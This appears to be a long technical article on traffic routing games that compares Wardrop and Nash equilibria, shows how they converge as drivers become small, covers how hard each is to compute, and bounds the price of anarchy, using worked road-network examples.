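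In the running example, each route is one link, so κ is 1. The slopes are 0.01 and 0.005 minutes per vehicle, and L is zero because the cost functions are straight lines. With single cars, θ is about 137, so the error on each route is at most about 137 vehicles. The actual error is about 27 vehicles if all drivers choose at random and a third of a vehicle in the pure equilibrium. With convoys of 100, the bound grows tenfold to about 1,370 vehicles, which is more than the whole Wardrop flow on route 1. The actual error is about 270 vehicles when all the convoys choose at random. The bound is therefore too loose to be useful in most practical cases, and Cominetti and colleagues know of no example in which it is exact.

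A more serious limitation is that c′min must be above zero at every flow, including zero. The standard road formula has zero slope on an empty road, because x⁴ is flat there, and a road with a constant travel time has zero slope everywhere. If the network contains either kind of road, θ is infinite and the bound gives no information. Jacquot and Wan's bound has the same weakness. The convergence theorem still applies, since it requires only that costs be continuous and never fall as flow rises, but it can't be used to work out how many players are enough.

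### Nearly flat roads

The bound must depend on the gentlest slope, because Cominetti and colleagues constructed a network in which the Nash and Wardrop flows can differ by any number of cars if travel time on some roads rises slowly enough with traffic.

In one version, drivers from two towns travel to the same city. Each town has its own bypass and its own access road to a bridge that both towns share. The bridge takes x minutes when x cars use it. Every other road takes 0.01x minutes, so each extra car adds 0.6 seconds. The first town sends 2,650 drivers and the second sends 2,703.

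At the Wardrop equilibrium, nobody from the first town takes the bridge, and a flow of 26.5 from the second town does. Both routes to the city take 26.5 minutes from the first town and about 26.8 minutes from the second.

With whole cars, one Nash equilibrium has 25 drivers from the first town and one from the second on the bridge. First-town drivers need 26.25 minutes on either route. Another car would add a full minute to the bridge crossing, so no first-town driver gains by switching to it. Second-town drivers on the bypass need 27.02 minutes, and one who switched to the bridge would need the same. The second-town driver already on the bridge needs 26.01 minutes and has no reason to switch.

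There are 26 possible patterns. The bridge always carries 26 cars, but anywhere from none to 25 of them can come from the first town. An extra car slows the bridge so much that nobody joins once 26 are there, and travel times on the bypasses depend too little on traffic to determine how many of the 26 come from each town. If drivers were infinitely small, that split would be determined, because each driver could respond to a difference of a fraction of a second.

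If the flat roads had a slope of 0.001 instead of 0.01, the gap could be 250 cars instead of 25. In general, the gap is w/(4β) for players of size w and roads of slope β. For any fixed slope, it still shrinks to zero as players get smaller, consistent with the theorem.

The gap is still small relative to the number of drivers, which has to grow with the square of 1/β to produce it. The 25 cars are about 0.5% of all drivers in the first version, and the 250 cars are about 0.05% of the half million drivers in the second. Travel times hardly differ either. In the equilibrium with 25 first-town drivers on the bridge, all trips but one are within about 15 seconds of their Wardrop times. A forecaster could safely use the Wardrop equilibrium to predict travel times, but would wrongly expect the first town's access road to be empty when 25 cars might be using it.

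### The Wardrop flow as a near-equilibrium

A flow can also be close to a Nash equilibrium in the sense that players have little to gain by leaving it. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can lower its cost by more than ε by changing its strategy alone. *Nash and Wardrop equilibria in aggregative games with coupling constraints* (Gentile, Parise and colleagues, 2017) showed that a Wardrop equilibrium of a game with finitely many players is an ε-Nash equilibrium, and that ε shrinks as the number of players grows.

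Their M players have divisible strategies, and the cost of using a link depends on the average of everyone's strategies. At a Wardrop equilibrium, a player gains nothing by changing its strategy as long as the average stays fixed. But the player's move does shift the average a little. If no strategy is larger than R, the shift is at most 2R/M. If L is the most that costs can change per unit of average flow, the cost per unit of traffic changes by at most 2RL/M. Since the player has at most R units of traffic, it can gain at most

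ε = 2R²L/M.

Doubling the number of players halves this limit. The new players can differ from the old ones, and the result also holds when players share a constraint, such as a cap on the total traffic that may enter a road.

In the running example, if traffic starts at the Wardrop flow and only one fleet reroutes, that fleet can save at most 4.2 seconds per vehicle when it is one of two equal fleets, 0.8 seconds when it is one of ten, and 0.08 seconds when it is one of a hundred. A dispatcher would hardly notice a saving of 0.8 seconds per vehicle, so the Wardrop flow could persist among ten fleets even though it is not exactly a Nash equilibrium.

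The limit on gains holds without a minimum slope, but it does not show how far apart the two flows are. To bound the distance between the average strategies, Gentile and colleagues also need costs to rise at a minimum rate. This distance bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, so with a hundred times as many players it falls by a factor of only 10, while the limit on gains falls by a factor of 100. In the example of the two towns, 25 cars can be on the wrong road while almost nobody's trip time changes by more than a quarter of a minute.

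### When one player stays large

All these theorems require the largest player to become small. Increasing the number of players is not enough, as the earlier example with three links shows. In that example, company A, with two of the five units of traffic, moved some of its traffic from link 1 to link 2, where the delay fell on company B.

Suppose B's traffic belongs to millions of independent drivers and A stays as it is. The independent drivers keep links 2 and 3 equally fast, and A equalizes its marginal costs on links 1 and 2, so it sends 0.55 units over link 2. Link 1 then takes 1.45 minutes and links 2 and 3 each take 2.36, whereas every trip takes two minutes at the Wardrop equilibrium. Total travel time is about 5% above Wardrop's, almost the same as when B was a single company. Dividing B's traffic among even more drivers would not change this, because A still controls 40% of the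 traffic.

Flows can match Wardrop's even when one player is large. In the running example, individual drivers cancel out the choices of a fleet with up to 2,500 of the 3,000 vehicles, because they make the same trip as the fleet and some of them use each route. In the three-link example, the independent drivers cannot use link 1, so they cannot fill the space that A leaves there.

The natural limit for such traffic is a mixed game, in which the large players keep their size and everyone else becomes infinitely small. Jacquot and Wan report that Wan had already extended Haurie and Marcotte's theorem to mixed games in which some players split their traffic and others are infinitely small from the start. For players who each keep to one route, Cominetti and colleagues only conjecture that a continuum can replace the small ones while companies such as Waze, FedEx or UPS remain large.

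### When drivers travel only sometimes

In the convergence theorem for one-route players, everyone travels and each player becomes a smaller part of the total traffic. Cominetti and colleagues also derive a limit for the earlier game, in which each driver travels independently with some probability. In this limit, each car stays the same size, but the number of potential drivers grows and the probability of travelling falls so that the expected amount of traffic approaches a fixed number.

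This fits traffic counts over short periods, because even someone who drives to work every morning has only a small chance of passing a particular point between 7:10 and 7:20.

In this limit the flows stay random, and the number of cars on each link approaches a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. If each driver travels with probability at most u, the probability of any event, such as more than 1,400 cars on a link, differs by at most u from its probability under a Poisson distribution with the same mean. If each person drives one day in a hundred, the difference is at most one percentage point.

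A Wardrop calculation still gives the means, but with adjusted travel times. The adjusted travel time on a link is the expected value of c(1 + X), where the 1 is the driver's own car and X, the number of other cars, is a Poisson variable with mean x. In the running example, the adjustment adds 0.01 minutes to route 1 and 0.005 minutes to route 2, so route 1 carries 1,333 cars on average, with a standard deviation of √1,333, or about 36.5 cars. The standard deviation was similar, about 35 cars, in the earlier example of 30,000 people who each drive one day in ten.

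When the cost function curves upwards, random variation in the number of other cars adds to the average delay, because busy days slow traffic more than quiet days speed it up. On the road at the start of this section, which averages 2,000 cars, this variation adds about 0.27 seconds and a driver's own car adds 0.18. Both effects are negligible there, but they matter on a road that only a few cars use.

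Braess's network shows how large the difference can be when there are few cars. Suppose a narrow link takes one hour for each car on it, a wide link always takes one hour, and the whole network has only one car on it on average. A driver who takes the zig-zag spends an hour on each narrow link, plus another hour for every other car they meet there. An outer route replaces one of the narrow links with a wide one, which is never slower, so nobody gains by taking the zig-zag and the paradox disappears.

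The paradox returns when there are 100 cars on average and each car on a narrow link adds a hundredth of an hour to the link's travel time. The adjusted Wardrop calculation puts an average of 98 cars on the zig-zag and one on each outer route, the same numbers as in the earlier pure equilibrium with 100 drivers.

Cominetti and colleagues connect this limit with the Poisson games that Roger Myerson introduced to analyze elections with an uncertain number of voters. The Wardrop equilibria with adjusted costs correspond exactly to the equilibria of such a game, so planners can calculate random flows the same way they calculate fixed ones.

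The Dublin traffic counts mentioned earlier illustrate the result. Cominetti and colleagues compare them with Poisson distributions that have the same means. This is a meaningful test because the mean of a Poisson distribution also determines its spread. They also say that real traffic is close to Poisson, at least when congestion is moderate.

But the match does not show that Dublin's drivers are in equilibrium. The counts would approach a Poisson distribution whatever routes people chose, as long as they decided independently whether to travel. Independence is a strong assumption, since a school holiday or heavy rain changes many people's plans at once and would make the counts vary more than in a Poisson distribution. The data are evidence against forecasting a single number for each road and treating every departure from it as an error.

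### When queues build up over time

All the results so far concern steady flows. During a rush hour, queues grow and shrink, and a driver's travel time depends on when the trip starts. In *Convergence of Approximate and Packet Routing Equilibria to Nash Flows Over Time* (2024), Olver, Sering and Vargas Koch asked whether a model with infinitely small drivers is still a good approximation under these conditions.

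The model goes back to the economist William Vickrey. Each link has a fixed travel time and a capacity, and a queue forms at its entrance when vehicles arrive faster than the capacity allows. At equilibrium, every driver reaches the destination as early as possible, given the queues they will meet along the way and not just those visible at departure.

Suppose 40 cars a minute leave a suburb. One road takes 10 minutes and lets 30 cars a minute through, and another takes 14 minutes and lets 20 through. At first everyone takes the faster road, where the queue grows by 10 cars a minute. After 12 minutes the queue has 120 cars and adds a four-minute wait, so both roads take 14 minutes. From then on, 30 cars a minute take the first road and 10 take the second, which keeps the queue and the travel times constant.

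In the model with whole vehicles, cars enter links one after another, so queues can differ slightly from those in the continuous model. These small errors keep arising and might add up to a different traffic pattern, because a queue that is one car too long can change the choices of the drivers who follow, and their choices affect later queues. Earlier work had shown that the two models converge if every vehicle's route is fixed in advance, but it did not establish whether drivers in the two models would choose similar routes.

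Olver and colleagues proved that the whole-vehicle and continuous models also converge at equilibrium. They first treat each vehicle as a clump of fluid that waits at every junction until all of it has arrived. An equilibrium with whole vehicles is then almost an equilibrium of the continuous model, because drivers leave each junction later than the earliest possible time by at most an amount proportional to the size of a vehicle.

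The main theorem shows that every such near-equilibrium stays close to the exact one. For any tolerance, if vehicles are small enough, the earliest possible arrival times at every junction stay within that tolerance of their exact equilibrium values for as long as traffic keeps flowing. Small errors do not build up, because a queue that is slightly too long tends to shrink back towards its proper length. The theorem also holds when drivers do not take the quickest route, provided that none of them could save more than a small amount of time by switching.

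In the continuous model, queues stay bounded if traffic enters no faster than the network's tightest bottleneck can handle. This bottleneck may consist of several links that together separate the origin from the destination. By the convergence theorem, queues also stay bounded when traffic consists of whole vehicles, if the vehicles are small enough.

The theorem does not give a formula for how small the players must be. It applies to a network of any shape, but all traffic must enter at one point at a constant rate and leave at one other point. A real rush hour does not meet these conditions, because it has many origins and destinations and its inflow rises and falls.

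## Which equilibrium is easier to compute

Replacing thousands of drivers with a continuum changes a forecast only slightly and usually makes the calculation much easier. A Wardrop equilibrium minimizes a single convex function, Beckmann's B, so computers can find one even for a large city. For whole cars and for fleets, how hard it is to find a Nash equilibrium depends on details such as whether all drivers make the same trip. With few players, however, a Nash equilibrium can be easier to find than a Wardrop equilibrium.

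### The Frank–Wolfe method

Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published a general method for minimizing convex functions in 1956. For several decades it was the most common way to compute Wardrop equilibria in practice, according to the textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025). The calculation starts from any flow that carries all the traffic and repeats four steps:

1. Fix the travel time on every link at its current value.
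2. Find the quickest route for each origin-destination pair at those times, and work out the flow if everyone took it. This "all-or-nothing" flow is only a target, because the quickest routes would usually be jammed if everyone really used them.
3. Move the current flow part of the way towards the target, by taking the same share of traffic off every route in use and adding it to the quickest ones. Choose the share that makes B as low as possible.
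4. Recalculate the travel times, and stop if the flow is close enough to equilibrium.

The method doesn't need a list of all the routes, which could have a billion entries. Step 2 finds only one route per origin-destination pair, which computers can do quickly even on large networks.

If step 3 moved all the traffic to the quicker route in every round, the traffic would jump back and forth for ever, and if it moved only one vehicle per round, the calculation would be very slow. The method of successive averages, a simpler relative of Frank–Wolfe, moves half the traffic in the first round, a third in the second, a quarter in the third and so on. It is slower than Frank–Wolfe, but Correa and Stier-Moses consider it especially useful for complicated models that exact techniques can't readily handle.

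With two routes, Frank–Wolfe finishes in one round because every possible division of the traffic lies between the two all-or-nothing flows. With a third route that takes 20 + x₃/100 minutes, it needs more than one round. The equilibrium then has 1,250, 1,500 and 250 vehicles on the three routes.

| Round | Target | Share moved | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 | Average excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
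| Start | | | 3,000.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 25 minutes |
| 1 | Route 2 | 56% | 1,333.3 | 1,666.7 | 0.0 | 200 seconds |
| 2 | Route 3 | 8.2% | 1,223.7 | 1,529.7 | 246.6 | 13.7 seconds |
| 3 | Route 1 | 1.6% | 1,251.5 | 1,505.8 | 242.7 | 5.3 seconds |
| 4 | Route 3 | 0.3% | 1,248.3 | 1,501.9 | 249.8 | 0.9 seconds |

### Knowing when to stop

The last column of the table shows how much longer the average trip takes than the quickest trip available at the current travel times. It equals the difference between the total travel time and what the total would be if every vehicle had the quickest current time, divided by the number of vehicles. Dividing the same difference by the quickest-time total instead gives the relative gap, the most common stopping measure. Both measures are zero at a Wardrop equilibrium and positive everywhere else, and both can be calculated without knowing the equilibrium.

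After round 4 the relative gap is 0.00065. *Transportation Network Analysis* considers a gap between 0.0001 and 0.000001 small enough for most purposes, so the calculation should continue a little longer. In this example, a gap of 0.0001 means the average trip is about 0.14 seconds longer than it has to be.

Because B is convex, the difference in total time also limits how far B can be above its minimum. After round 4, B is at most 44 vehicle-minutes above it. Stopping when the flows barely change between rounds is less reliable, since a programming error may also cause an algorithm to stall.

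### Faster methods and larger networks

Round 3 in the table shows the main weakness of Frank–Wolfe. Route 3 was already about three vehicles short of its equilibrium flow, but the method removed four more because it takes the same share off every route except the quickest. It then had to put them back in round 4. Correa and Stier-Moses attribute the method's sometimes slow convergence to this zigzagging around the equilibrium. Most commercial programs still used it in 2010 because it was good enough in practice.

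Newer methods choose more carefully which traffic to move. Several of them keep a "bush" for each origin, a set of links that contains no loops. One of these, Algorithm B, compares the slowest and quickest ways through the bush to each junction and moves

(difference in travel time) / (sum of the slopes of the cost functions on the links where they differ)

vehicles from the slower to the quicker, or all the vehicles it can if there are fewer. This equalizes the two times exactly if the cost functions are straight lines, and approximately otherwise. Applied after round 2 in the table, the formula moves 27 vehicles from route 2 to route 1 and leaves route 3 alone. The average excess falls to 2.5 seconds, compared with 5.3 under Frank–Wolfe. Between rounds, the algorithm can drop links that carry no traffic and add links that offer a shortcut. Two other bush methods rebalance all the roads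 into a junction at once. Origin-based assignment does this with average travel times, and LUCE solves a small equilibrium problem at each junction.

In *Compressed Traffic Assignment with the Augmented Lagrangian Method*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the common task of solving a network again after a small change in demand. They used two of today's large test networks, the Chicago region and Philadelphia. Their method keeps the busiest routes as separate variables and allows only limited adjustments to the many minor ones. This cut computing time by half to three quarters and kept the results highly accurate. Leaving the minor routes at their expected flows worked almost as well.

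Published solution times depend heavily on the exact problem. *Bicriteria Traffic Assignment* (Aguirre, Kleywegt and Monteiro, 2026) tested 17 networks on a harder version, in which drivers differ in how they weigh tolls against time. When these weights varied continuously, the paper's algorithm took 0.03 seconds for Sioux Falls, 6 seconds for Barcelona and 25 seconds for central Berlin. None of the five methods compared reached the required accuracy within six hours on the three largest networks, Chicago, Philadelphia and Gold Coast, which each have over a million origin-destination records. But a method that Stella Dafermos published in 1972 solved all 17 networks when there were only five types of driver, the accuracy target was looser, and the three largest networks were allowed up to a day.

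### Letting drivers switch one at a time

For whole cars, the simplest method is best-response switching. Drivers who could save time switch one at a time to their quickest route, counting the delay their own car would add, until nobody can gain. Each switch lowers Rosenthal's sum R by the time saved, so this always ends at a pure Nash equilibrium. Sagnol and Borndörfer show that it also works for drivers of unequal size if travel times are straight-line functions of flow.

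R also limits how many switches drivers can make. Suppose a million drivers each need at most an hour at the start, and all link times are whole numbers of seconds. R then starts at no more than 3.6 billion seconds, because it never exceeds the total travel time when travel times rise with traffic. Each switch lowers R by at least one second, so there are at most 3.6 billion switches. Each switch requires a search for the quickest route, so the computation is large, but not impossibly large.

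The limit is much weaker if travel times can be enormous. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar proved in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria* (2004) that in some networks, drivers starting from some traffic patterns need exponentially many switches to reach any equilibrium, even if they switch in the best possible order. By the argument above, this can happen only if some travel times are exponentially larger than the smallest saving. No real road network has travel times like that, so the result is weak evidence that switching would be slow in a city.

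### An easy case and a hard one

If all drivers have the same origin and destination, an equilibrium can be found quickly without switching. Fabrikant and colleagues replace each link with n parallel copies, where n is the number of drivers. Each copy has room for one car, and the copies take c(1), c(2), … and c(n) minutes. They then find the flow of n cars through this larger network with the lowest total travel time. This is a minimum-cost flow problem, for which fast algorithms exist that never split a car. The best flow uses the fastest copies of each link first, so its total travel time in the larger network equals R, and a flow with the lowest possible R is an equilibrium.

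In the running example, route 1 becomes 3,000 one-car roads that take 10.01, 10.02 and so on up to 40 minutes. Route 2 becomes 3,000 one-car roads that take 15.005, 15.01 and so on up to 30 minutes. The 3,000 fastest of these 6,000 roads are 1,333 copies of route 1 and 1,667 copies of route 2, which is the equilibrium derived earlier.

With several origin-destination pairs, this method can fail because the minimum-cost flow may send half a car along one route and half along another. Divisible traffic can be split this way, so Fabrikant and colleagues use almost the same construction, with thin slices of traffic instead of cars, to approximate a Wardrop equilibrium efficiently for any number of pairs.

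For whole cars with different origins and destinations, finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete. PLS, or polynomial local search, is a class of problems that ask for a solution that no small change can improve. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution and find an improvement if there is one. Such a solution always exists because improvements can't go on for ever, but there may be too many of them to work through. A problem in this class is PLS-complete if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class. Another PLS-complete problem is finding a delivery tour that no small rearrangement of a certain kind would shorten.

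The proof turns a puzzle into a traffic game. The puzzle has a set of on-off switches and a list of trios of switches. Each trio carries a penalty if all three of its switches are in the same position. The task is to find a setting where no single flip lowers the total penalty. In the game, each switch is a driver who chooses "on" or "off", and each trio has one link for its "on" drivers and another for its "off" drivers. A link takes no time with one or two drivers, but with three it takes as long as the trio's penalty. When a driver changes position, the time saved equals the drop in the total penalty, so an equilibrium of the game solves the puzzle. In this simple version, the links a driver uses need not form a route. Most of the full proof constructs a road network that works the same way.

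An equilibrium can be hard to find even with few drivers. Ackermann and Skopalik (2010), in *Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria in Network Congestion Games*, showed that finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete even with three drivers when some drivers may not use some roads, as when narrow streets are closed to lorries. The difficulty comes from the number of routes, since a chain of 30 pairs of parallel links has over a billion. If the number of links is fixed, an efficient method exists for any number of drivers.

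Games with players of unequal size can be harder still, because they may have no pure equilibrium. *On the Complexity of Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria in Congestion and Local-Effect Games* proves that deciding whether one exists is strongly NP-hard, even for a fixed number of players. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. "Strongly" means that the problem stays hard even if all the numbers in it are small, so, unlike route switching by equal drivers, it would not become easy with realistic travel times.

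When travel times rise linearly with traffic, a pure equilibrium always exists, so the problem is finding one. Fotakis, Kandiros and colleagues note in *Node Max-Cut and Computing Equilibria in Linear Weighted Congestion Games* that efficient methods can find an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can cut its travel time by more than a fixed factor.

### How hard fleets are

If all fleets have the same straight-line cost function on each link, a Nash equilibrium minimizes a convex function, so it is about as easy to compute as a Wardrop equilibrium. It is harder to compute when fleets have different cost functions on the same link, for example because congestion delays heavy lorries more than vans.

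Klimm and Warode (2018), in *Complexity and Parametric Computation of Equilibria in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games*, studied costs of the form ax + b, where a and b may differ between fleets as well as between links. They proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even with two fleets on a network that can be drawn without crossing links. Problems in PPAD can be solved by following a chain from a given end to another end, which always leads to an answer but may take exponentially many steps. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game is also PPAD-complete.

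Klimm and Warode's method starts with no traffic and tracks the equilibrium as the fleets' traffic grows to its full amount. A new step begins whenever a fleet starts or stops using a link. The traffic only grows if all fleets have the same costs, but if their costs differ, it sometimes has to shrink before it can grow further.

The same paper shows that computing a Wardrop equilibrium is also PPAD-complete when different classes of infinitely small drivers have different straight-line cost functions. The toll problem that Aguirre and colleagues solved stays convex even though drivers value money differently, because the toll does not depend on traffic and one more car adds the same delay for everyone.

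For curved costs that all fleets share, the general picture is still incomplete, according to *Monotonicity, Uniqueness and Frank–Wolfe Dynamics in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games*. This July 2026 paper asks when fleets reach an equilibrium by a continuous version of the Frank–Wolfe method. At every moment, each fleet moves its traffic towards the routes with the lowest marginal cost at current flows. With n fleets, the process approaches the set of equilibria from any starting point if every cost function satisfies

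x·c″(x) ≤ [2(n + 1)/(n − 1)]·c′(x)

at every flow x. This limits how sharply travel times may curve upwards, and the limit gets stricter as the number of fleets grows. For costs of the form axᵈ + b, the power d can be at most 7 with two fleets, 5 with three, and 3 with a very large number. The fourth-power road formula therefore qualifies with up to five fleets. The equilibrium is then also unique on any network, while with six or more fleets some networks have several.

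The paper also studies a slightly smoothed version of the process, for which the condition cannot be relaxed in general. For example, with three fleets and a sixth-degree polynomial, the flows can drift away from a resting point after a small disturbance. On parallel roads, a resting point is stable even without the condition if every fleet uses every road. These results do not bound how long the fleets take to get close to equilibrium, so they do not show that the computation is fast.

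### An experiment with N players

Cabannes, Laurière and colleagues (2021) compared the two calculations in *Solving N-player dynamic routing games with congestion*. In their model, traffic changes over time, and a vehicle's travel time on a link depends on the share of all vehicles on that link when it enters. They computed Nash equilibria for N vehicles with the fastest suitable algorithm in OpenSpiel, a software library for games, and used a different algorithm for the version with a continuum of drivers. The time for ten rounds of the N-player calculation grew exponentially with N, while the time for the continuum calculation did not depend on the number of vehicles.

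The researchers then gave the continuum's equilibrium strategy to N separate vehicles and measured how much time one vehicle could save on average by changing its own strategy. On two parallel roads, the saving was close to zero with more than 20 vehicles. On Braess's network, it came close to zero only with more than 30 vehicles, when a vehicle could save about 0.05 time units on a trip of 3.75.

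The researchers also ran the continuum calculation on the Sioux Falls network, with 76 links and 14,000 vehicles, half travelling in each direction between two points. After 100 rounds, a driver could still save 1.55 time units on a trip of about 27, or nearly 6%, so the calculation had not quite reached equilibrium. They could not compute the saving in the N-player game with so many vehicles, so the evidence that the approximation is accurate comes only from the two small networks.

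The exponential growth is also partly due to the choice of algorithm. OpenSpiel's methods are for games in general and do not use Rosenthal's sum. In a game with steady flows, a minimum-cost flow calculation easily handles 3,000 drivers on two roads.

### When Nash is easier

With only a few players and routes, a computer can list every combination of choices and check whether any player would gain by switching. The two convoys that had to cross a river and a hill had only four combinations, and comparing travel times showed that none was stable. Deciding whether a stable combination exists is NP-hard for large games.

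The list is even shorter when the players are identical, because only the number on each route matters. The five convoys that chose between a wide and a narrow road have 32 combinations of choices but only six possible counts. The only equilibrium has two convoys on the narrow road. With 3,000 identical drivers on three parallel routes, there are only about 4.5 million possible counts.

Listing finds pure equilibria exactly for any travel times, including those affected by tolls that jump at a threshold or traffic lights that respond to demand, where minimizing B may not give an equilibrium. A Wardrop calculation with curved costs usually gives only a close approximation after many rounds. It would also be the wrong model for a few large convoys, since their traffic is not divisible.

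The advantage disappears quickly as players are added. Ten different players with three routes each have 59,049 possible combinations of routes, and 30 players have about 200 trillion.

| Model | Does an equilibrium exist? | Is it unique? | How hard is it to compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinitely small drivers (Wardrop) | Yes, if travel times are continuous | Travel times are; link flows are too if times strictly rise with flow | Easy if all drivers have the same delays; PPAD-complete if classes have different straight-line costs |
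| Players who keep to one route | A pure one always exists for equal sizes, but not always for unequal sizes | Often not | Easy for equal sizes and one shared trip; PLS-complete for different trips; NP-hard to tell whether unequal players have a pure one |
| Fleets that divide their traffic | Yes, if travel times rise at a steady or increasing rate | Not always; yes for shared straight-line costs | Easy for shared straight-line costs; PPAD-complete if these differ between fleets; not settled for curved costs in general |

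## Predicted waste of time and the effect of tolls

Drivers who choose their own routes usually spend more total time on the road than they would if a central controller assigned the routes. The price of anarchy measures this waste as the total travel time at equilibrium divided by the total at the system optimum, in the worst case a given model allows. If a game has several equilibria, the one with the longest total travel time is used. A planner who uses Wardrop's model does not underestimate congestion for ordinary cars, even though the price of anarchy is much higher for Nash equilibria than for Wardrop equilibria.

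### Pigou's two roads

The standard example simplifies the two roads that Pigou described in 1920. The first road always takes an hour. The second takes x hours when a share x of the traffic uses it, so it takes a full hour only if everyone is on it. In the Wardrop equilibrium all traffic takes the second road, and the average trip lasts an hour. A controller minimizing the average time would send half the traffic down each road, which would cut the time on the second road to half an hour and the average to ¾ of an hour. The ratio of the equilibrium average to this minimum is 4/3.

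If the traffic consists of n equal drivers, each adds 1/n of an hour to the second road. Everyone taking that road is still an equilibrium. But one driver may also stay on the first road, since that driver would need an hour on either. A second driver could not stay there, because the other road would then take less than an hour even with one more car. With one driver on the first road, the average time is

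1 − (n − 1)/n² hours.

That is 0.75 (the optimum) for two drivers, 0.91 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. If K equal fleets share the traffic, they put K/(K + 1) of it on the second road, the same share as K + 1 drivers do when one of them stays on the first.

### The limit under Wardrop

No network with straight-line travel times wastes a larger share of time than Pigou's two roads. To see why, let x be the Wardrop flow on each link and y the flow at the system optimum. At the frozen equilibrium times, no other way of routing the traffic has a lower total, so

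sum of x·c(x) ≤ sum of y·c(x).

Each term on the right equals y·c(y) + y·[c(x) − c(y)]. The first parts sum to the optimal total. If c(x) = ax + b, the second part is a·y(x − y). For a given x, this is largest when y is half of x, where it equals ax²/4, which is at most a quarter of x·c(x). The equilibrium total is therefore at most the optimal total plus a quarter of the equilibrium total, so it is at most 4/3 of the optimal total. The argument works for any network and any number of origin-destination pairs.

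For curved travel times, a larger fraction replaces the quarter. The limit becomes 1.63 if travel times are polynomials in flow of degree at most 2, 1.90 for degree at most 3 and 2.15 for degree at most 4. Roughgarden shows that networks like Pigou's are again the worst. There is no limit if the degree can be arbitrarily high, because the second road then loses almost all its delay as soon as a few drivers leave it.

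The figure of 2.15 also applies to the fourth-power road formula, but networks come close to it only under extreme congestion. At capacity, congestion accounts for only 13% of travel time, and the argument above applies only to that part. If no link is over capacity at equilibrium, the waste is at most 7.5% of the optimal total. If links carry up to twice their capacity, it is at most about 61%.

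The ratio also changes with the amount of traffic. Wang, Shao and Wu (2026), in *Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games*, cite studies of real networks in which it rises and falls as demand grows, stays far below the worst-case limits and returns to one in heavy congestion. They prove that when travel times increase linearly with traffic, the ratio is highest at one end of any range of demand over which the sets of routes in use stay the same.

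The running example follows this pattern. Up to 250 vehicles an hour there is no waste, because all drivers choose route 1 and the system optimum also puts them there. Above 250, the system optimum sends some vehicles to route 2, but drivers don't choose it until traffic exceeds 500. At 500 the Wardrop total is 7,500 vehicle-minutes and the optimum is 7,083, so the waste is 417 vehicle-minutes, or 5.9% of the optimum. The waste stays at 417 vehicle-minutes as traffic grows further, so its percentage falls, reaching 0.6% at 3,000 vehicles an hour.

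### Larger ratios for whole drivers

A Nash equilibrium can be much worse. In the earlier example with three towns and four drivers, the drivers spend ten hours in total at the equilibrium in which everyone makes a detour, compared with four if everyone drives directly, a ratio of 5/2.

In 2005 Baruch Awerbuch, Yossi Azar and Amir Epstein, and independently George Christodoulou and Elias Koutsoupias, proved that this is the worst possible ratio for equal drivers and straight-line travel times. The proof starts like the one for Wardrop's model, but a driver who considers their optimal route must count their own car there. Adding this condition over all drivers gives

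sum of x·c(x) ≤ sum of y·c(x + 1).

For whole numbers x and y, y(x + 1) is at most x²/3 + 5y²/3. The equilibrium total is therefore at most 5/3 of the optimum plus a third of itself, so it is at most 5/2 of the optimum. The two sides of the inequality are equal when y is 1 and x is 1 or 2. These values occur in the three-town example, where each link that takes time carries one car at the optimum and one or two when everyone detours.

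With players of unequal size, the limit rises to (3 + √5)/2, or about 2.62. The same three towns reach this limit if each of the two players who start at U has 1.618 units of traffic instead of one. The detours then take 18.94 unit-hours in total, and the direct trips take 7.24.

### The limit for fleets

For fleets that can divide their traffic and travel times that increase linearly with traffic, Cominetti and colleagues proved an upper bound of 3/2. With K fleets, the bound is (3K + 1)/(2K + 2), which is 7/6 for two fleets and exceeds the Wardrop bound of 4/3 for more than five. The actual ratio can also exceed 4/3: in the earlier example of a fleet that hurts itself by sending a tenth of its traffic over a slow road, the equilibrium total is 3.89 and the optimum is 2.9, a ratio of 1.34.

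Roughgarden and Florian Schoppmann later sharpened the bound to ((1 + √2)/2)², or about 1.46, for networks where every link's travel time is proportional to its flow. A fleet with flow f on a link at equilibrium and g at the optimum adds a term f(g − f) to the equilibrium condition, which is at most g²/4. If a link's total flow is x at equilibrium and y at the optimum, adding up the condition over all links shows that the sum of x² is at most the sum of xy + y²/4, which gives the bound.

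If some roads take a fixed time, the limit goes back up to 3/2, and games with many fleets can come arbitrarily close to it. For example, suppose each fleet has one unit of traffic, which can use either a route made of three links of its own or routes made of four links that belong to other fleets. Each link takes x minutes when it carries x units of traffic. Each link is also open to a third of a unit of individual drivers, whose alternative is a road that always takes 1.5 minutes. At equilibrium, the individual drivers use the links, and every fleet keeps half its traffic on its own links and spreads the other half thinly over the other fleets' links. Each link then carries 1.5 units and accounts for 2.25 unit-minutes. If the fleets kept to their own links and the individual drivers took the fixed-time road, the total per link, including those drivers' time, would be 1.5 unit-minutes.

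### Why cities need not expect these ratios

The ratio of 5/2 comes from links with one or two cars on them. If we replace each driver in the three-town example with two drivers of half the size, the pattern of detours is no longer an equilibrium. A driver from U to V still needs three hours for the detour, but the direct link would take only 2½ hours, including the delay from the driver's own car.

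The proof for Wardrop's model shows how quickly the extra waste disappears in general. When no player is larger than w, counting one's own traffic adds at most w·a·y per link to the right-hand side. Suppose that every link the optimum uses carries at least N times the traffic of the largest player. For straight-line travel times, the ratio in a pure equilibrium is then at most

(4/3) × (1 + 1/N).

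The formula gives 2.67 for N = 1, slightly above the exact limit of 2.62. It gives 1.47 with ten drivers on every link and 1.35 with a hundred. The formula does not include the number of drivers in the whole city. A thousand side-by-side copies of the three-town network would have 4,000 drivers but the same ratio of 5/2.

Other researchers have studied this limit for more general travel times. According to Cominetti and colleagues, Feldman and others (2016) found upper bounds on the price of anarchy as the number of players grows and each player's share of the traffic shrinks, but did not show that the traffic patterns converge. Cominetti and colleagues' theorem, described earlier, covers the convergence of both the traffic patterns and the price of anarchy. Wang and colleagues cite work by Wu and others (2023) on convergence along sequences of games with whole players.

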